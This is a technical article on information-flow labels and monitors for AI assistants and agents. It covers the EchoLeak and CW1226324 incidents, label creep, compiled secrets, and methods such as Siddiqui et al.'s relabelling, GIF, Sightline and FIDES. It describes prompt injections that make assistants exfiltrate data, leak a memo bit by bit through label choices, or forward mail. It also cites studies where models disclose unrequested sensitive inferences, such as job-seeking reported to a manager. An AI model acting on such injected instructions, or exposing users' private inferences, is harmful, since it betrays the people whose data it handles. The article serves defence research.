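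Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) describes a newer policy that stops Copilot from using emails from outside the organisation. The policy is a simple form of Biba's rule against reading less trustworthy data. It does not depend on the model's judgement, and it would have kept the EchoLeak email out of the context. The preview was due to begin in June 2026, and Microsoft has since moved general release from January to June 2027. The policy is off by default, and a sales team that turned it on could no longer ask Copilot what a customer had written in an email. It also does not block a malicious paragraph in a file that a colleague has downloaded and saved.

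### The checks that failed

VentureBeat's description of an "identical outcome" in the two incidents, in which Copilot processed data that it was explicitly restricted from touching, fits only CW1226324. In that incident, the summaries stayed with the person who wrote the emails. EchoLeak did not need Copilot to read anything forbidden, and it could have delivered data to a stranger.

| Check | CW1226324 | EchoLeak |
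|---|---|---|
| May the user read the item? | Passed | Passed |
| May the assistant read the item? | Software skipped the check in two folders | Attack worked without breaking this rule |
| May the destination receive data with the context label? | Answer went to a permitted reader | No such check |
| Is the source trustworthy enough to influence the assistant? (Biba) | Played no part | Classifier failed to stop the email |

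In CW1226324, therefore, the software bypassed an existing "no read up" check that applied to the assistant's own level. In EchoLeak, the "no write down" check was missing, and the defences used in its place did not compare labels.

Copilot Chat already displays the highest-priority label in a conversation. To block EchoLeak, it would have had to check that the destination was cleared for that label before letting a request out. Using the highest-priority label instead of a true join would not have mattered, because the attacker's server was not cleared for any internal label. The software would also have needed to treat unlabelled files as internal by default. Labels would also have to reach the code that sends the request, and Microsoft's 2026 prototypes attempt this by passing labels between tools.

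## Labelling an answer by everything the model has read

To control where a newly written answer may go, a monitor needs a label for it. The cautious choice is the context label, the join of the labels of everything the model has read. In a long conversation, this label soon rises so high that the assistant can do little with the answer. The label can also be too low, because documents that are harmless individually can reveal a secret together.

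### Why every word gets the full label

A language model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word). At each step it computes how likely every possible token is to come next:

P(next token | all the tokens in the context).

In the usual design, a mechanism called attention gives every earlier token some weight in this calculation. The weight on one sentence may be tiny, but it can still change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses. The chosen token then joins the context and influences all the later ones. If the merger memo leads the model to write "though the date may change", those words still affect the rest of the answer even if the software then deletes the memo.

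A safe label for the answer has to dominate the label of every document in the context, and the join is the least restrictive label that does. If the monitor gave the answer a label that did not dominate the memo's, someone whose clearance equalled that label could read the answer but not the memo, and the answer might contain something from the memo. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes tracking labels through language models as an open problem. It concludes that, for now, an output must carry the union of its inputs' labels, which leads to "label explosion", where every piece of data ends up with every label. *Kairos* (2026) likewise notes that labelling the whole context taints much of what an agent produces.

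Other recent designs use the same rule. In *Agenra* (2026), one untrusted source makes the whole combination untrusted. *SPA* (2026) also counts the data that determines whether a step runs, which covers implicit flows. When one model plans everything from one context, the context label already covers implicit flows, because the model's actions and words depend on the same text.

### Five requests in one channel

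Ana's assistant serves the personnel channel, which is labelled Confidential {HR} and has two members, Ana and Ben. The assistant starts with the context label Internal {}, reads anything Ana is cleared for, and raises the label after each read. This time, the search about pay rises returns only the pay review, and the search for the next question returns the merger memo.

| Ana's request | Document added | Context label | Cleared readers | Post allowed? |
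|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much leave do staff get? | Handbook, Internal {} | Internal {} | Ana, Ben, Dev | Yes |
| When do the pay rises take effect? | Pay review, Confidential {HR} | Confidential {HR} | Ana, Ben | Yes |
| Could anything delay them? | Merger memo, Secret {Merger} | Secret {Merger, HR} | Ana | No |
| How do we claim travel costs? | Handbook, Internal {} | Secret {Merger, HR} | Ana | No |
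| Please thank Ben for his help. | None | Secret {Merger, HR} | Ana | No |

After the third request, the assistant can no longer post anything in the channel, even a thank-you. The handbook is no more secret than before, but the model would now have the memo in its context when writing about it. Ben also learns something from the silence, because it began when Ana asked about delays.

Each new document the model reads can remove people from the set of cleared readers but never add any. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that if a monitor blocks a message because a recipient is missing from this set, no further reading will unblock it. An agent that responds to the refusal by doing more research may shrink the set further.

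Ana could start a new conversation to return the assistant to Internal {}, but the assistant would lose everything from the old one. If it wrote itself a summary first, the summary would be labelled Secret {Merger, HR}. Restoring a copy of the context from before the third request would be safe, because nothing in that copy depends on the memo. Ana could also have asked about delays last, after the assistant had posted the other four replies. Limiting the assistant to documents that everyone in the channel may read would prevent the creep altogether, but then it could not use the memo to answer Ana. Other proposals label an answer only by the documents that influenced it, or hide labelled data from the planner.

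The monitor must also apply the join before it decides whether to allow a call. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside the company in a single call. If the monitor checks only the current context label, it allows the call, because the agent has not read the ledger yet. It has to check the label the context would have after the read.

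### Dividing the work among several agents

Another way to limit label creep is to have one agent read merger papers while another, with its own context, posts to the channel. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, examined how much such arrangements can achieve. Their simulator contains no language model. It represents a task as a set of tool calls, some of which need the results of others, and divides the calls among several agents. There are only two labels, low and high. Some calls bring in high data, and any agent that receives or forwards high data stays high from then on, because nothing in the simulator can lower a label. They measured the cost as:

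utility loss = high-sensitivity tool calls / all tool calls.

A call counts as high-sensitivity if it brings in high-sensitivity data or its agent is already labelled high. Gregory and colleagues generated over 9,000 random tasks of up to 20 calls and ran them on ten networks of agents. One network changed with each task and contained exactly the links the task needed. They used its loss as a baseline to separate the loss caused by a poor arrangement from the loss inherent in the task.

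Denser networks, which have a larger share of the possible direct links between agents, lost less. Across the nine fixed networks, density and loss had a rank correlation of −0.96. Messages that pass through other agents cause the difference. For example, if a merger agent sends a result to a drafting agent through a hub, the hub becomes high. When a handbook agent later sends an answer to the channel agent through the same hub, the channel agent becomes high too, although it needed nothing about the merger. With five agents and four sensitive calls in a task of 20, the hub design added about five percentage points of loss to the baseline, a hierarchy added four, a ring added three, and a network with every possible link added none.

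The −0.96 figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from nine networks, five of them random, and the simulator's rule that forwarding a message contaminates an agent makes some such relationship almost inevitable. In a real system, ordinary code could forward a message without showing it to the hub's model, and the hub's label would stay low.

Increasing the number of agents from five to 20 also reduced the loss, since each context then received less of the sensitive data. But more agents need more links, all of which have to be monitored, and a fully linked network grows from 10 links to 190. Gregory and colleagues suggest sparser random networks as a compromise. In one kind, each possible link exists with a probability of 30%, which would mean 70% fewer links on average than in a full network. However, they discarded any network that left an agent cut off, and the five-agent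 network they tested had 70% of the possible links, only 30% fewer than a full one.

Grouping the sensitive tools under a few agents reduced the loss on every network. A single banking agent could handle all the financial data, for example. Grouping helped the baseline network most, so the gap between the baseline and the other networks widened. A company that groups its sensitive tools can therefore still lose much of the benefit by routing messages badly.

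None of these changes removed the loss, and some loss was unavoidable because of how it was measured. If ten of a task's 20 calls bring in high data, the loss is at least 50% on any network, because the measure counts those ten calls as part of the loss. Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone is not enough and that agents will also need a way to declassify data.

The simulation can compare arrangements, but it cannot show how many of a company's requests would fail, because it counts exposure to sensitive data whether or not anything would be blocked. Ana's second request would count as a loss, although the assistant could post the answer. On the other hand, the simulation has only two labels and no categories, so it cannot represent some changes of label. In the example company, a merger agent and a personnel agent that exchange messages both end up at Secret {Merger, HR},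 a label that neither started with. The tasks and the order of their steps were also random, whereas a sensible planner might leave the sensitive reads until last.

Kravchenko and colleagues measured how much work real models could complete under strict labels. They used 20 multi-step office tasks designed so that restrictions would accumulate. When the monitor blocked an action, their system told the agent which permitted steps might get around the block, such as asking a named authority for approval. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of its runs with this help and 35% without it. No attack succeeded in either case. Some blocks came from missing approvals or steps in the wrong order, so the 35% cannot be attributed to label creep alone. The result does show that a monitor can stop most of the work even when no attack succeeds in testing.

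### Harmless documents that add up to a secret

The join is the safe label only if the combined documents reveal nothing more sensitive than the most sensitive of them. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs classified information in the United States, covers cases where the combination reveals something more sensitive. Under section 1.7(e), officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the standards for classification and does not appear in any single item.

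Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, quotes an example from a 1959 US Atomic Energy Commission bulletin. A single shipping record may cover so little material that staff treat it as unclassified, but enough of these records together can reveal a total that deserves a higher classification. A company has the same problem with its delivery notes. Suppose each of 200 notes is labelled Internal {}, but a competitor could work out from the year's total how much the factory can make. If Ben asks the assistant for the total, it adds up the figures in seconds, and the context label stays at Internal {} because joining a label with itself changes nothing.

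In general, let λ(S) be the label that someone who sees every document in the set S ought to have as a clearance. Seeing more documents together never reveals less, so for any two sets A and B:

λ(A ∪ B) ≥ λ(A) ∨ λ(B).

The join rule assumes that the correct label for a set of documents equals the join of their separate labels. In a compilation, the correct label is strictly higher, and we can't calculate how much higher from the separate labels because they don't record what the documents reveal about one another. Someone would have to assign labels to combinations of documents, and 30 documents have more than a billion combinations.

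Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site, thought that officials should not classify such compilations if the compiler had added nothing of substance. An adversary can collect unclassified items too, so classifying the finished list protects very little. He preferred what he called the keystone principle, which forbids dividing a secret into pieces that are all unclassified. If a puzzle shows a secret picture, at least one key piece must be secret. Enough of the shipping records must carry the higher classification to keep anyone from working out the total from the rest.

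If the company followed this principle, the join would work again, because any context that revealed the total would include a note with a higher label, which would raise the context label. But warehouse staff could no longer read some of the notes they need, and the company would have to know in advance which conclusions it wants to protect. Quist quotes a 1950 letter in which the Atomic Energy Commission took another approach, telling a contractor to give Top Secret protection to a file of Secret documents if their combination would yield Top Secret information. Software could similarly raise the context label once an agent had read, say, more than 20 delivery notes. The executive order also allows staff to apply markings from a written classification guide, and a company could list known dangerous combinations in a similar guide for its monitor to check. Both methods miss any combination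 that nobody has thought of.

Quist also argued that releasing an unclassified item does no damage by definition, so the damage from releasing any number of them adds up to zero. This assumes that damage is additive, but the executive order concerns a relationship that exists only between the items. His rule also covers only compilers who add no judgement or information of their own, such as a clerk who sorts public records. It would cover an assistant that sorts delivery notes, but not one that concludes a merger is likely after reading about a visiting bank, late meetings and a trip to a competitor's town, because that assistant has added its own judgement.

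AI also makes compilation easier. According to OECD's *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks* (2026), the Pentagon withdrew 25 years of unclassified reports because adversaries might use AI to combine them into detailed profiles of weapons' vulnerabilities. The withdrawal applies the keystone principle late, since anyone who had already downloaded the reports still has them. ISOO (2026), the office that oversees US classification, confirmed in March that the executive order's requirements apply to AI systems, but its notice gives no guidance on compilations.

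### How often models combine the pieces

An assistant can make such inferences without being asked. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks for a weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor, and a search for "non-compete validity". It infers that the user may be looking for another job and says so in the report, which goes to the user's manager.

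Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 synthetic cases in which no single tool result supported the sensitive conclusion but two to five results together did. On average, six models completed the requested task in 98.0% of cases and disclosed the conclusion in 88.6%. Disclosure rose from 78.7% when the conclusion required two results to 93.4% when it required five. Instructions to reveal only what the task required barely helped when the models answered without extended reasoning. With reasoning turned on, the most effective instruction still left disclosure at 69.8%. These results show that current models seldom withhold an inference just because nobody asked for it. They don't measure how often assistants leak in ordinary use, because every case was designed to contain a secret and the useful part of each tool result came with a piece of it.

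Labels would work badly for the expense report. If the user's calendar and search history are labelled for the user alone, the monitor blocks the whole report, including the restaurant bill. If the labels let the manager read each source, the monitor allows the inference too.

Sometimes the facts that reveal a secret are split among several agents, and no single agent reads them all. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) gave agents separate tables, such as one linking customer numbers to names and another linking them to purchases. A questioner then collected facts from each agent and combined them. When the agents only reasoned step by step before answering, two of the three models tested blocked just 31–39% of the sensitive queries. This is close to a worst case, because the questioner had a correct plan from the start. The defence that best balanced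 secrecy with usefulness let the agents share their records of the conversation and refuse a query if any one of them objected. It blocked 86–90% of sensitive queries, while 66–70% of harmless requests still succeeded. With the shared record, the agents can consider everything the questioner has already learned, which they can't tell from the labels on their own tables.

An agent's outgoing messages can likewise reveal more together than separately. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,001 research tasks, most of which require an agent to alternate between a company's private files and the web. In one example, the agent searches the web twice for a retailer's traffic growth in 2020, finds that it was 15%, and uses that figure in its next web search. Someone who sees only the searches can guess that the retailer's traffic grew by 15%. A small model, Qwen3-4B, leaked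 at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks. Training that penalised revealing searches cut this to 6.5% and raised the share of correct answers from 48.7% to 58.1%. Training for correct answers alone made the leaks worse.

In this case, the context label is high enough that a strict monitor would block every web search once the agent had read a private file, as with Copilot. The risk arises when a company relaxes the rule and approves searches one at a time. Each search may look harmless on its own, so the approver also needs to see the earlier ones.

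### A model trained on labelled documents

Training also moves information from documents into a model. It adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. As with the search index, a program that has read every document writes the weights, so they need the join of all the training documents' labels. Since every token the model writes depends on its weights as well as its context:

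answer label = weights' label ∨ context label.

Suppose the company fine-tunes its assistant (trains the existing model further) on the handbook, the pay review and the merger memo. The weights are then Secret {Merger, HR}, and so is every answer. The assistant could not answer even Ana's first question, about leave, in the channel, and starting a new conversation would not help because the weights stay the same. Only people cleared for every training document could use the assistant.

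It is hard to establish that the model has forgotten the memo and that this label is therefore excessive. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) includes results for five earlier tests of whether a particular text was in a model's fine-tuning data. On three collections of texts, the tests scored 0.57 to 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of texts outside the training data, they identified only 1.3–2.4% of the training texts. A company that ran these tests and found no trace of the memo would have learned very little. The tests also don't measure whether a clever question could get the model to reveal the memo's contents.

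The simplest solution is to train the model only on documents that all its users may read and to retrieve the rest, since the software can check a label before each read. The alternative is to train a separate model for each label, like the 20 networks in Özgür and Uygun's NATO design. The example company would need up to 12 models, each trained on the documents that its label dominates.

The Daily Perspective's *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (2026) reports a Pentagon plan to train military models on classified intelligence. Under Bell–LaPadula, such a model's label would need to be the join of the labels on every intelligence report it was trained on, and its users would need clearances that cover that label.

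A further difficulty is that a model's label can change if the model keeps learning after its release. ISOO distinguishes "open" systems, which may adapt to what users enter, from "closed" ones, which change only when their developers modify them. The label of a closed system's weights stays fixed between updates. If Ana mentioned the merger in a private conversation with an open system and the system learned from it, the weights would become Secret {Merger} and Ben would lose access to the assistant. ISOO advises agencies to consider which kind of system they have before entering classified information, but it does not specify how to classify the trained weights.

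A model trained only on public text can still produce something secret. *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that Pentagon officials have warned that generative models could combine unclassified information from their training data and unintentionally output classified information. Under the join rule, the weights of a model trained only on public text, and all its answers to public questions, would still be labelled public.

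## Keeping only the labels of the documents that shaped the answer

The context label is too strict when a document in the context did not shape the answer. Ana's assistant could have written its sentence about 1 April from the pay review alone, even with the merger memo in its context. If software could establish this, the sentence could carry the pay review's label and go to the channel.

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) proposes a rule that keeps the labels of the documents that influenced the answer and drops the rest. The test is whether the model would have been nearly as likely to write the same answer without the more secret documents. The method doesn't try to trace each word to its source.

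### Scoring the answer without the secret documents

Let x be the request, C the context, and y the answer that the model wrote from all of C. For a more permissive label L′, the software keeps only the documents whose labels L′ dominates. Call this smaller context C|L′. The label L′ is λ-similar to the context label if:

U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C|L′) ≤ λ.

Here U is a score for how readily the model would produce y, and λ is a number, the largest loss in that score that the company will accept. For U, Siddiqui and colleagues use the negative of perplexity:

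perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the i-th of the answer's n tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token. Suppose the tokens in the sentence about 1 April have an average probability (a geometric mean) of 0.8 with all the documents and 0.7 without the memo. The perplexity rises from 1.25 to about 1.43. The loss of 0.18 is within 0.2, the value of λ in one of their experiments, so the label without the memo passes. The model writes nothing new during this test. It only scores the answer it has already written.

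Because perplexity is averaged over all the tokens in an answer, the test can miss a single secret word. Suppose a 100-token answer contains one secret word from the memo, and removing the memo lowers that word's probability from 0.9 to 0.01 but leaves the other tokens' probabilities unchanged. The perplexity rises only from 1.25 to 1.31. The lower label would pass the test even though the answer still contains the secret word, so releasing the answer under that label would be unsafe.

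### The search and the second run

The search starts at the context label and works down through the more permissive ones. In Ana's case, the context holds the handbook, the pay review and the merger memo, whose labels can combine in four ways.

| Label | Documents kept | Is "1 April" still a likely answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret {Merger, HR} | All three | Yes (starting point) |
| Secret {Merger} | Handbook and memo | No, the date is missing |
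| Confidential {HR} | Handbook and pay review | Yes |
| Internal {} | Handbook | No, the date is missing |

The software chooses Confidential {HR}, which the channel can receive. When a label fails, the search skips the labels below it, on the assumption that removing more documents cannot make the answer more likely. This assumption can be wrong because irrelevant documents sometimes distract a model, so the search may miss a usable label.

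Sometimes two labels pass and neither dominates the other. In one of Siddiqui and colleagues' examples, documents A, B and C together contain everything needed to answer a question, but so do A and D. The software then has to choose between the labels on some other basis, such as where the answer is going.

To protect the memo, the software then discards the first answer and runs the model again on only the documents whose labels the chosen label dominates. It returns this second answer with the chosen label. The memo is not in the context when the model writes the second answer, even if a word from it appeared in the first answer or a prompt injection made the test give the wrong result. If the test wrongly found that the memo didn't matter, the second answer is less complete or less accurate, but the memo's text stays secret. Siddiqui and colleagues relate their method to secure multi-execution,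 an older technique that runs a program once for each security level and replaces any input above that level with a dummy value.

The search adds model runs, and in the worst case they grow exponentially with the number of documents. Fourteen documents with unrelated labels have 16,384 possible combinations. With only two labels, such as public and secret, one extra test is enough. A company that knows the destination in advance can skip the search and retrieve only documents the destination may receive. The search is therefore most useful when nobody yet knows who will see the answer, such as when the company stores answers for reuse or an employee may later forward an email.

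### Results with Llama-2

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, a family of models from 2023. Models have improved so much since then that the results are mainly of historical interest.

The researchers built three test collections. The first had 128 documents containing invented people's social security numbers and dates of birth, each with its own label. For each of 64 questions, the software received 14 documents and had to find every smallest sufficient combination of labels. The second collection had pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles, with 3,465 questions. The third had 40 handwritten conversations with an agent that searched the web, email or a calendar. For comparison, the researchers also asked the model which documents it had used.

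| Test | What counts as success | 7 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal records, search | Exactly the right set of labels | 85.94% | 85.94% |
| Personal records, asking the model | Exactly the right set of labels | 1.59% | 12.70% |
| News articles, search | More permissive label found where one was possible | 56.72% | 39.26% |
| Agent conversations, search | More permissive label found where one was possible | 85% | 95% |
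| Agent conversations, asking the model | More permissive label found where one was possible | 45% | 80% |

The 85.94% is somewhat inflated, because the model scored the correct answer from the collection instead of its own answer, and an extra filter for unimportant labels raised the result from about 81%. The comparison also put asking the model at a disadvantage, because the model had to pick from 16,384 combinations after seeing one worked example. Asking worked much better when there were only two labels, and better still with the larger model, so the gap has probably narrowed with newer models. However, a model's report about its own sources can be wrong, and a prompt injection can influence it.

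The news results are weaker than the table suggests. A more permissive label was possible for only 647 of the questions. The plain join would have been exactly right for the other 2,818, or 81% of the total, compared with about 75% for the search. The join's mistakes were all too restrictive, while the search with the smaller model chose too permissive a label in about 23% of cases. When an ordinary search program selected the articles, the smaller model found the more permissive label in 49.77% of the cases where one was possible. Performance was also very sensitive to λ, and its best value differed between collections, so a company would have to tune it on its own documents.

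Siddiqui and colleagues compared the answers from both runs with the correct answer using ROUGE-L, which measures textual overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. When a more permissive label was possible, the second answer scored 0.005 to 0.025 higher than the first. Running the model without the untrusted source lowered the score by 0.31 to 0.34 when that source was essential.

In the news and agent tests, the labels recorded whether a source was trustworthy, not whether it was secret. The same search works for both kinds of label, but no experiment included an attacker trying to learn the contents of a document the software had left out.

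### How many bits the choice of label can reveal

The guarantee covers the text of the second answer. But the software chooses the label by scoring the first answer, which the model wrote with the memo in its context. The memo's contents can therefore affect which label the software chooses, and a reader may be able to see that label.

Suppose someone has planted a sentence in the handbook telling any assistant to quote the merger memo if it names Heron Ltd as the target. Ana then asks the assistant to post the date of the pay rises in the channel. If the memo names Heron Ltd, the first answer quotes it, the test without the memo fails, and the label does not drop, so nothing appears in the channel. If the memo names another company, the label drops to Confidential {HR} and the date appears. Ben can therefore tell whether the memo names Heron Ltd through an implicit flow, even though the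 model did not have the memo when it wrote the words he receives.

Siddiqui and colleagues do not calculate the size of this leak, but it has a simple upper limit. Suppose a reader's clearance dominates m of the labels that the software can choose. The reader can then see at most m + 1 outcomes, which are an answer with one of those labels or no answer at all. Once the label is fixed, the second answer depends only on documents the reader may already see, so anything it reveals about the others must come from the choice of label:

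bits revealed per answer ≤ log₂(m + 1).

Ben's clearance dominates two of the four labels in the table for Ana's request, so he sees an answer with one of those two labels or no answer at all. With three possible outcomes, each request can reveal at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the software could choose any of the company's 12 labels, four of which Ben's clearance dominates, the limit would be about 2.32 bits. The average leak is smaller when one outcome is much more common than the others. For example, if an answer with the same label appears 95% of the time and Ben sees no answer the rest of the time, each request reveals about 0.29 bits on average.

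More detailed labels allow a larger leak. In the test with personal records, a reader cleared for 13 of the 14 documents might see an answer based on any of 8,192 combinations of those 13. One answer could then reveal up to 13 bits about the remaining document, for example if a prompt injection made the model encode a number from it by choosing which of the others to use. This limit doesn't cover other covert channels, such as the time the search takes.

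A few bits reveal far less than the full text of a memo, but an attacker can repeat the trick, and 20 yes-or-no answers can single out one possibility among about a million. A secret can also be as short as one bit, such as whether a merger is planned. The plain context label reveals less in this example, because the memo's presence blocks the post regardless of its contents. Ben would learn only that the search had returned something he isn't allowed to read.

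Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2015) described the same weakness in ordinary programs whose labels change as they run, in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems*. In their example, h is a secret that is either true or false. The program first sets a public variable l to true and a temporary variable to false. If h is true, the program sets the temporary variable to true, and that variable's label becomes secret. If the temporary variable is still false, the program sets l to false. At the end, l equals h but still has a public label.

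Their remedy is to give each label a label of its own. In Ana's case, the software chose Confidential {HR} by examining an answer that depended on all three documents, so the choice itself would be labeled Secret {Merger, HR}. The monitor then could not let the choice determine whether a post appears in Ben's channel. This closes the leak but removes the benefit of the search. *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* (2022) lists other remedies, including a ban on raising labels in ways that depend on sensitive data. A similar ban on lowering them would stop the search from helping Ana. The safe alternative is to set the label based on the destination before the model reads anything. A company that accepts a small leak could instead offer only two labels and limit how many answers each reader can trigger.

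### GIF: measuring influence by small changes

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with soft ones that record how much information an output carries about each input. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to measure this, Geometric Information Flow, which estimates influence without having the model write a second answer.

Inside the model, each token of the input is a list of numbers. GIF considers what would happen if someone added a little random noise to the numbers for one stretch of text, such as a paragraph of the memo. If the probabilities of the next token would barely change, the paragraph has little influence on that token. If they would change a lot, anyone who sees the token learns something about the noise. GIF estimates the amount as:

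flow = ½ log det(I + τM),

where τ is the size of the noise, M describes how strongly a change in each direction affects the next token's probabilities, and I is the identity matrix. In an example with a job application, GIF attributed 82 bits of flow to an instruction hidden in the applicant's CV and 27 to the employer's own hiring criteria. These figures measure sensitivity to small changes. They do not mean that a reader could recover 82 bits of the CV.

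In a computer-checked proof, Štorek and colleagues showed that, as the noise approaches zero, the true flow exceeds GIF's estimate by at most an error that shrinks faster than τ. The proof concerns tiny changes to the text the model received, but someone protecting a memo needs to know what would happen if the memo said something entirely different.

When a model is confident, a document can decide its answer even though the measured flow from that document is close to zero. Suppose Ben asks whether a merger is planned and the model, having read the memo, gives "yes" a probability of 99.9%. Small changes to the memo's numbers leave the answer at "yes", so the measured flow is close to zero, but a memo announcing the end of the merger talks would have produced "no". Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sightline* that GIF's signal must shrink as the model's confidence approaches certainty,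 even when the text decides the answer. Such confidence is common. In a fifth of its outputs, Qwen3-8B, one of the models they tested, left less than 1% of the probability for other tokens.

Štorek and colleagues give an example in which an agent turns private notes into a public comment that includes a neighbour's name but not his address. GIF assigns the address zero flow, and they present the ability to certify zero flow as an advantage. The address is indeed absent from the comment, but Xu and colleagues' result means that a low score alone cannot establish its absence.

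GIF also did worse on privacy leaks than on prompt injections. In tests with agents running on six models, Štorek and colleagues used GIF's rankings to separate runs that broke a policy from runs that did not. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best average scores were 0.91 and 0.92 on two collections of prompt injections, but 0.75 on a collection of privacy leaks. The scoring program was given the private or malicious words in advance. In practice, GIF would instead pass the most influential passages to a second model, which would decide whether their use was harmful.

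### Sightline: reading the model's attention

Xu and colleagues designed Sightline for ordinary programs that fill in a template and send it to a language model. Sightline records how strongly the model attended to each input while writing the output. In a standard language model, only attention carries information from one token's position to another. Xu and colleagues proved that if no attention leads from an input to the output, small changes to that input do not affect the output.

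A model can attend to text without using it. Text that receives very little attention may also have influenced the output, since different text in the same place might have attracted much more. Sightline therefore learns which patterns of attention indicate real use from examples in which three large models had judged whether each input affected the output. Asking a small model that question directly still worked badly in 2026. When Xu and colleagues tried it with Qwen3-8B, the model answered yes for nearly 99% of the inputs.

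Inputs that score below a cutoff then lose their labels. To set the cutoff for a miss rate of 1%, one could take an input that influenced the output from each of 999 groups of programs, rank these inputs by Sightline's score, and use the tenth-lowest score. If a new group resembles the 999, an influential input drawn from it has at most a 1% chance of falling below the cutoff. With a 1% target, Sightline removed 43.9–65.6% of the unnecessary labels across four models, compared with 22.4–37.7% for the best competing method. Sightline took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. But only 12–14% of the inputs in these programs had no influence on the output, so even a perfect method would have removed a modest share of all labels. The share may be higher for an assistant that retrieves many irrelevant documents.

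Sightline also handles repeated text well. If the date of the pay rises is in both the pay review and the memo, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, so a method that deletes one document at a time may count neither as an influence. When Xu and colleagues added two extra copies of a text, such a method's score fell from at least 92.9 to between 54.0 and 68.8, where guessing would score 50. Sightline scored at least 99.0. Siddiqui and colleagues' method avoids this problem because its second run can use whichever copy the reader is allowed to see.

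Xu and colleagues tested Sightline against other methods on 120 steps at which a Qwen3-8B agent under attack called a tool. With a target miss rate of 5%, Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep and had a measured miss rate of 3.9% per run of the agent. The next best method removed 38.3%. When they also blocked consequential tool calls with an untrusted label, none of the 34 malicious calls got through.

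### What a miss means when the document is secret

The 3.9% is the chance of a miss after picking an episode at random, then a tool call within it, then one input that influenced the call. It is not the share of episodes that contained a miss. If the missed input is the merger memo, the software removes the memo's label even though the memo shaped the answer, and the monitor may then send the original text to someone who isn't cleared for it. The miss does no harm if another document with an equally strict label remains, but the memo is often the only document with a label that strict.

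Someone who wants the memo can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 3.9% chance of success, 20 attempts would have a 55% chance of at least one leak. An attacker could do better by looking for the kinds of question on which the method fails. The calibration assumes that new calls resemble those used to set the cutoff, and an attacker has reason to make calls that don't.

Short, confident answers are an obvious target for attackers. "Is a merger planned?" invites a one-word answer that reveals the secret. In a separate analysis on Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues set each method to miss 5% of influential inputs overall. Among the fifth of outputs in which the model was most confident, Sightline missed 10.1% and GIF missed 27.4%. Setting a separate cutoff for each level of confidence kept Sightline's miss rate within the 5% target at every level, but it then removed fewer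 unnecessary labels.

The miss rate also depends on what the judges counted as influence. Xu and colleagues define an input as flowing to the output only if the output visibly reflects it. A judge might not notice the memo's influence in the phrase "though the date may change", or in an answer where the first letters of the sentences spell the target's name. If the judges overlook such a flow, Sightline's failure to detect it does not count as a miss.

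A company could use Sightline to choose the label quickly and still run the model again on the permitted documents, as Siddiqui and colleagues do. If Sightline then missed the memo's influence, the answer would be poorer but would not expose the memo's text, because the memo could affect only the choice of label.

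## FIDES: hiding labelled data from the model that plans

The influence methods let a model read everything and then estimate which documents shaped its answer. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a research system from Microsoft that keeps most labelled text away from the model that makes the decisions, which leaves less influence to estimate. This model, the planner, can have a document sent somewhere without reading it.

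### The labelled planning loop

Costa and colleagues describe a "basic planner" that adds every message (the user's request, each tool result and the model's own output) to the conversation history. At each turn of the agent's loop, it sends the whole history to the language model.

They attach a two-part label to every message, tool call and argument. One part is an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and the other is a reader set. A single untrusted source makes a combination untrusted. The loop handles labels in four steps:

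1. The model's output gets the context label.
2. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels of the call and its arguments against a policy. If the check fails, the tool does not run.
3. The tool's result gets the join of the labels on the call, the arguments and all the data the tool read.
4. The result enters the history, and the context label rises if it has to.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. A consequential action, such as paying a bill, may go ahead only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. A message may go out only if everyone who will receive it is allowed to read what it contains:

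recipients ⊆ readers(message).

The first policy resembles Biba's rules, and the second is the *-property written with reader sets.

With the basic planner, both policies run into label creep. One email from a stranger makes the context untrusted for the rest of the conversation, so the agent can no longer take any consequential action.

### One email task, two planners

An example from Costa and colleagues shows how FIDES avoids this. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to Ben in a chat message. One of the emails is from a stranger and includes an instruction to forward her mail to an outside address.

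| Step | Basic planner | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Read the emails | Text enters the context, which becomes untrusted | Text goes into a variable, and the context stays trusted |
| Write the summary | The planner's own model writes it | An isolated model reads the variable and puts its summary in a second variable |
| Send it to Ben | The call is untrusted, so the policy refuses it | The call is trusted and its message is untrusted, so the policy allows it |

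In FIDES, the planner's model sees a placeholder such as #read_emails_0 where the text would have been. The software decides what to hide by a simple test:

hide an item if and only if the context label does not dominate the item's label.

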